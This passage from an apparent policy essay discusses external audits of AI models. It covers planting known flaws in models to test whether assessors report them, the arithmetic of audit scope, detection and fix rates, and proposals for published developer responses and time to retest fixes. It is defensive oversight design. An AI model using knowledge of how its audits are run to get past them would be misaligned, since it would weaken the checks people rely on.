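Re-checks are a bigger problem because, while engineers could measure a chimney again ten days later, a second assessor may be no better than the first at judging whether a model has harmful tendencies. One answer is to plant a known flaw and see whether the assessor reports it. Rahman (2012), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, developed a similar idea in theory, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. A funding body could occasionally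 give an assessor a model with a planted flaw, like those in AuditBench, though natural flaws may differ from planted ones.

### What deeper access can add

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised access. An evaluation's usefulness depends partly on what happens before and after the testing, because an audit reduces risk directly only if a problem falls within its scope, the assessor finds it and the developer fixes it.

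Suppose a developer has 100 serious problems and agrees to a scope that covers 50 of them. The assessor finds 40% of those, or 20. In the Belfer study, 14% of significant findings had a documented response. If the developer fixes that share of the 20, it fixes about 3 problems. Deeper access that doubled the assessor's success rate would raise this to about 6. If the developer instead fixed 70% of the original 20 findings, it would fix 14 problems without any extra testing. Doing both would raise the total to 28.

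Developers may actually fix well over 14% of findings, and if they already fix 70%, deeper access is worth much more. This uncertainty is a good reason to require developers to publish responses. A developer could have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to accept or dispute each serious finding and describe what it changed. It could withhold details from the public that would help attackers, as long as the assessor could see them and confirm the fix.

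Deeper access can also widen an audit's scope, because embedded assessors may find problems outside any agreed list. Assessors who have to work within a developer's limits, as in the Hugging Face investigation, should at least have some time for questions they choose themselves.

Assessors also need time to come back and test the developer's fixes. An assessor with 40 days could spend 30 looking for problems and keep 10 for retesting. This would make the search less thorough, but the assessor could check whether the developer had repaired the problems found.
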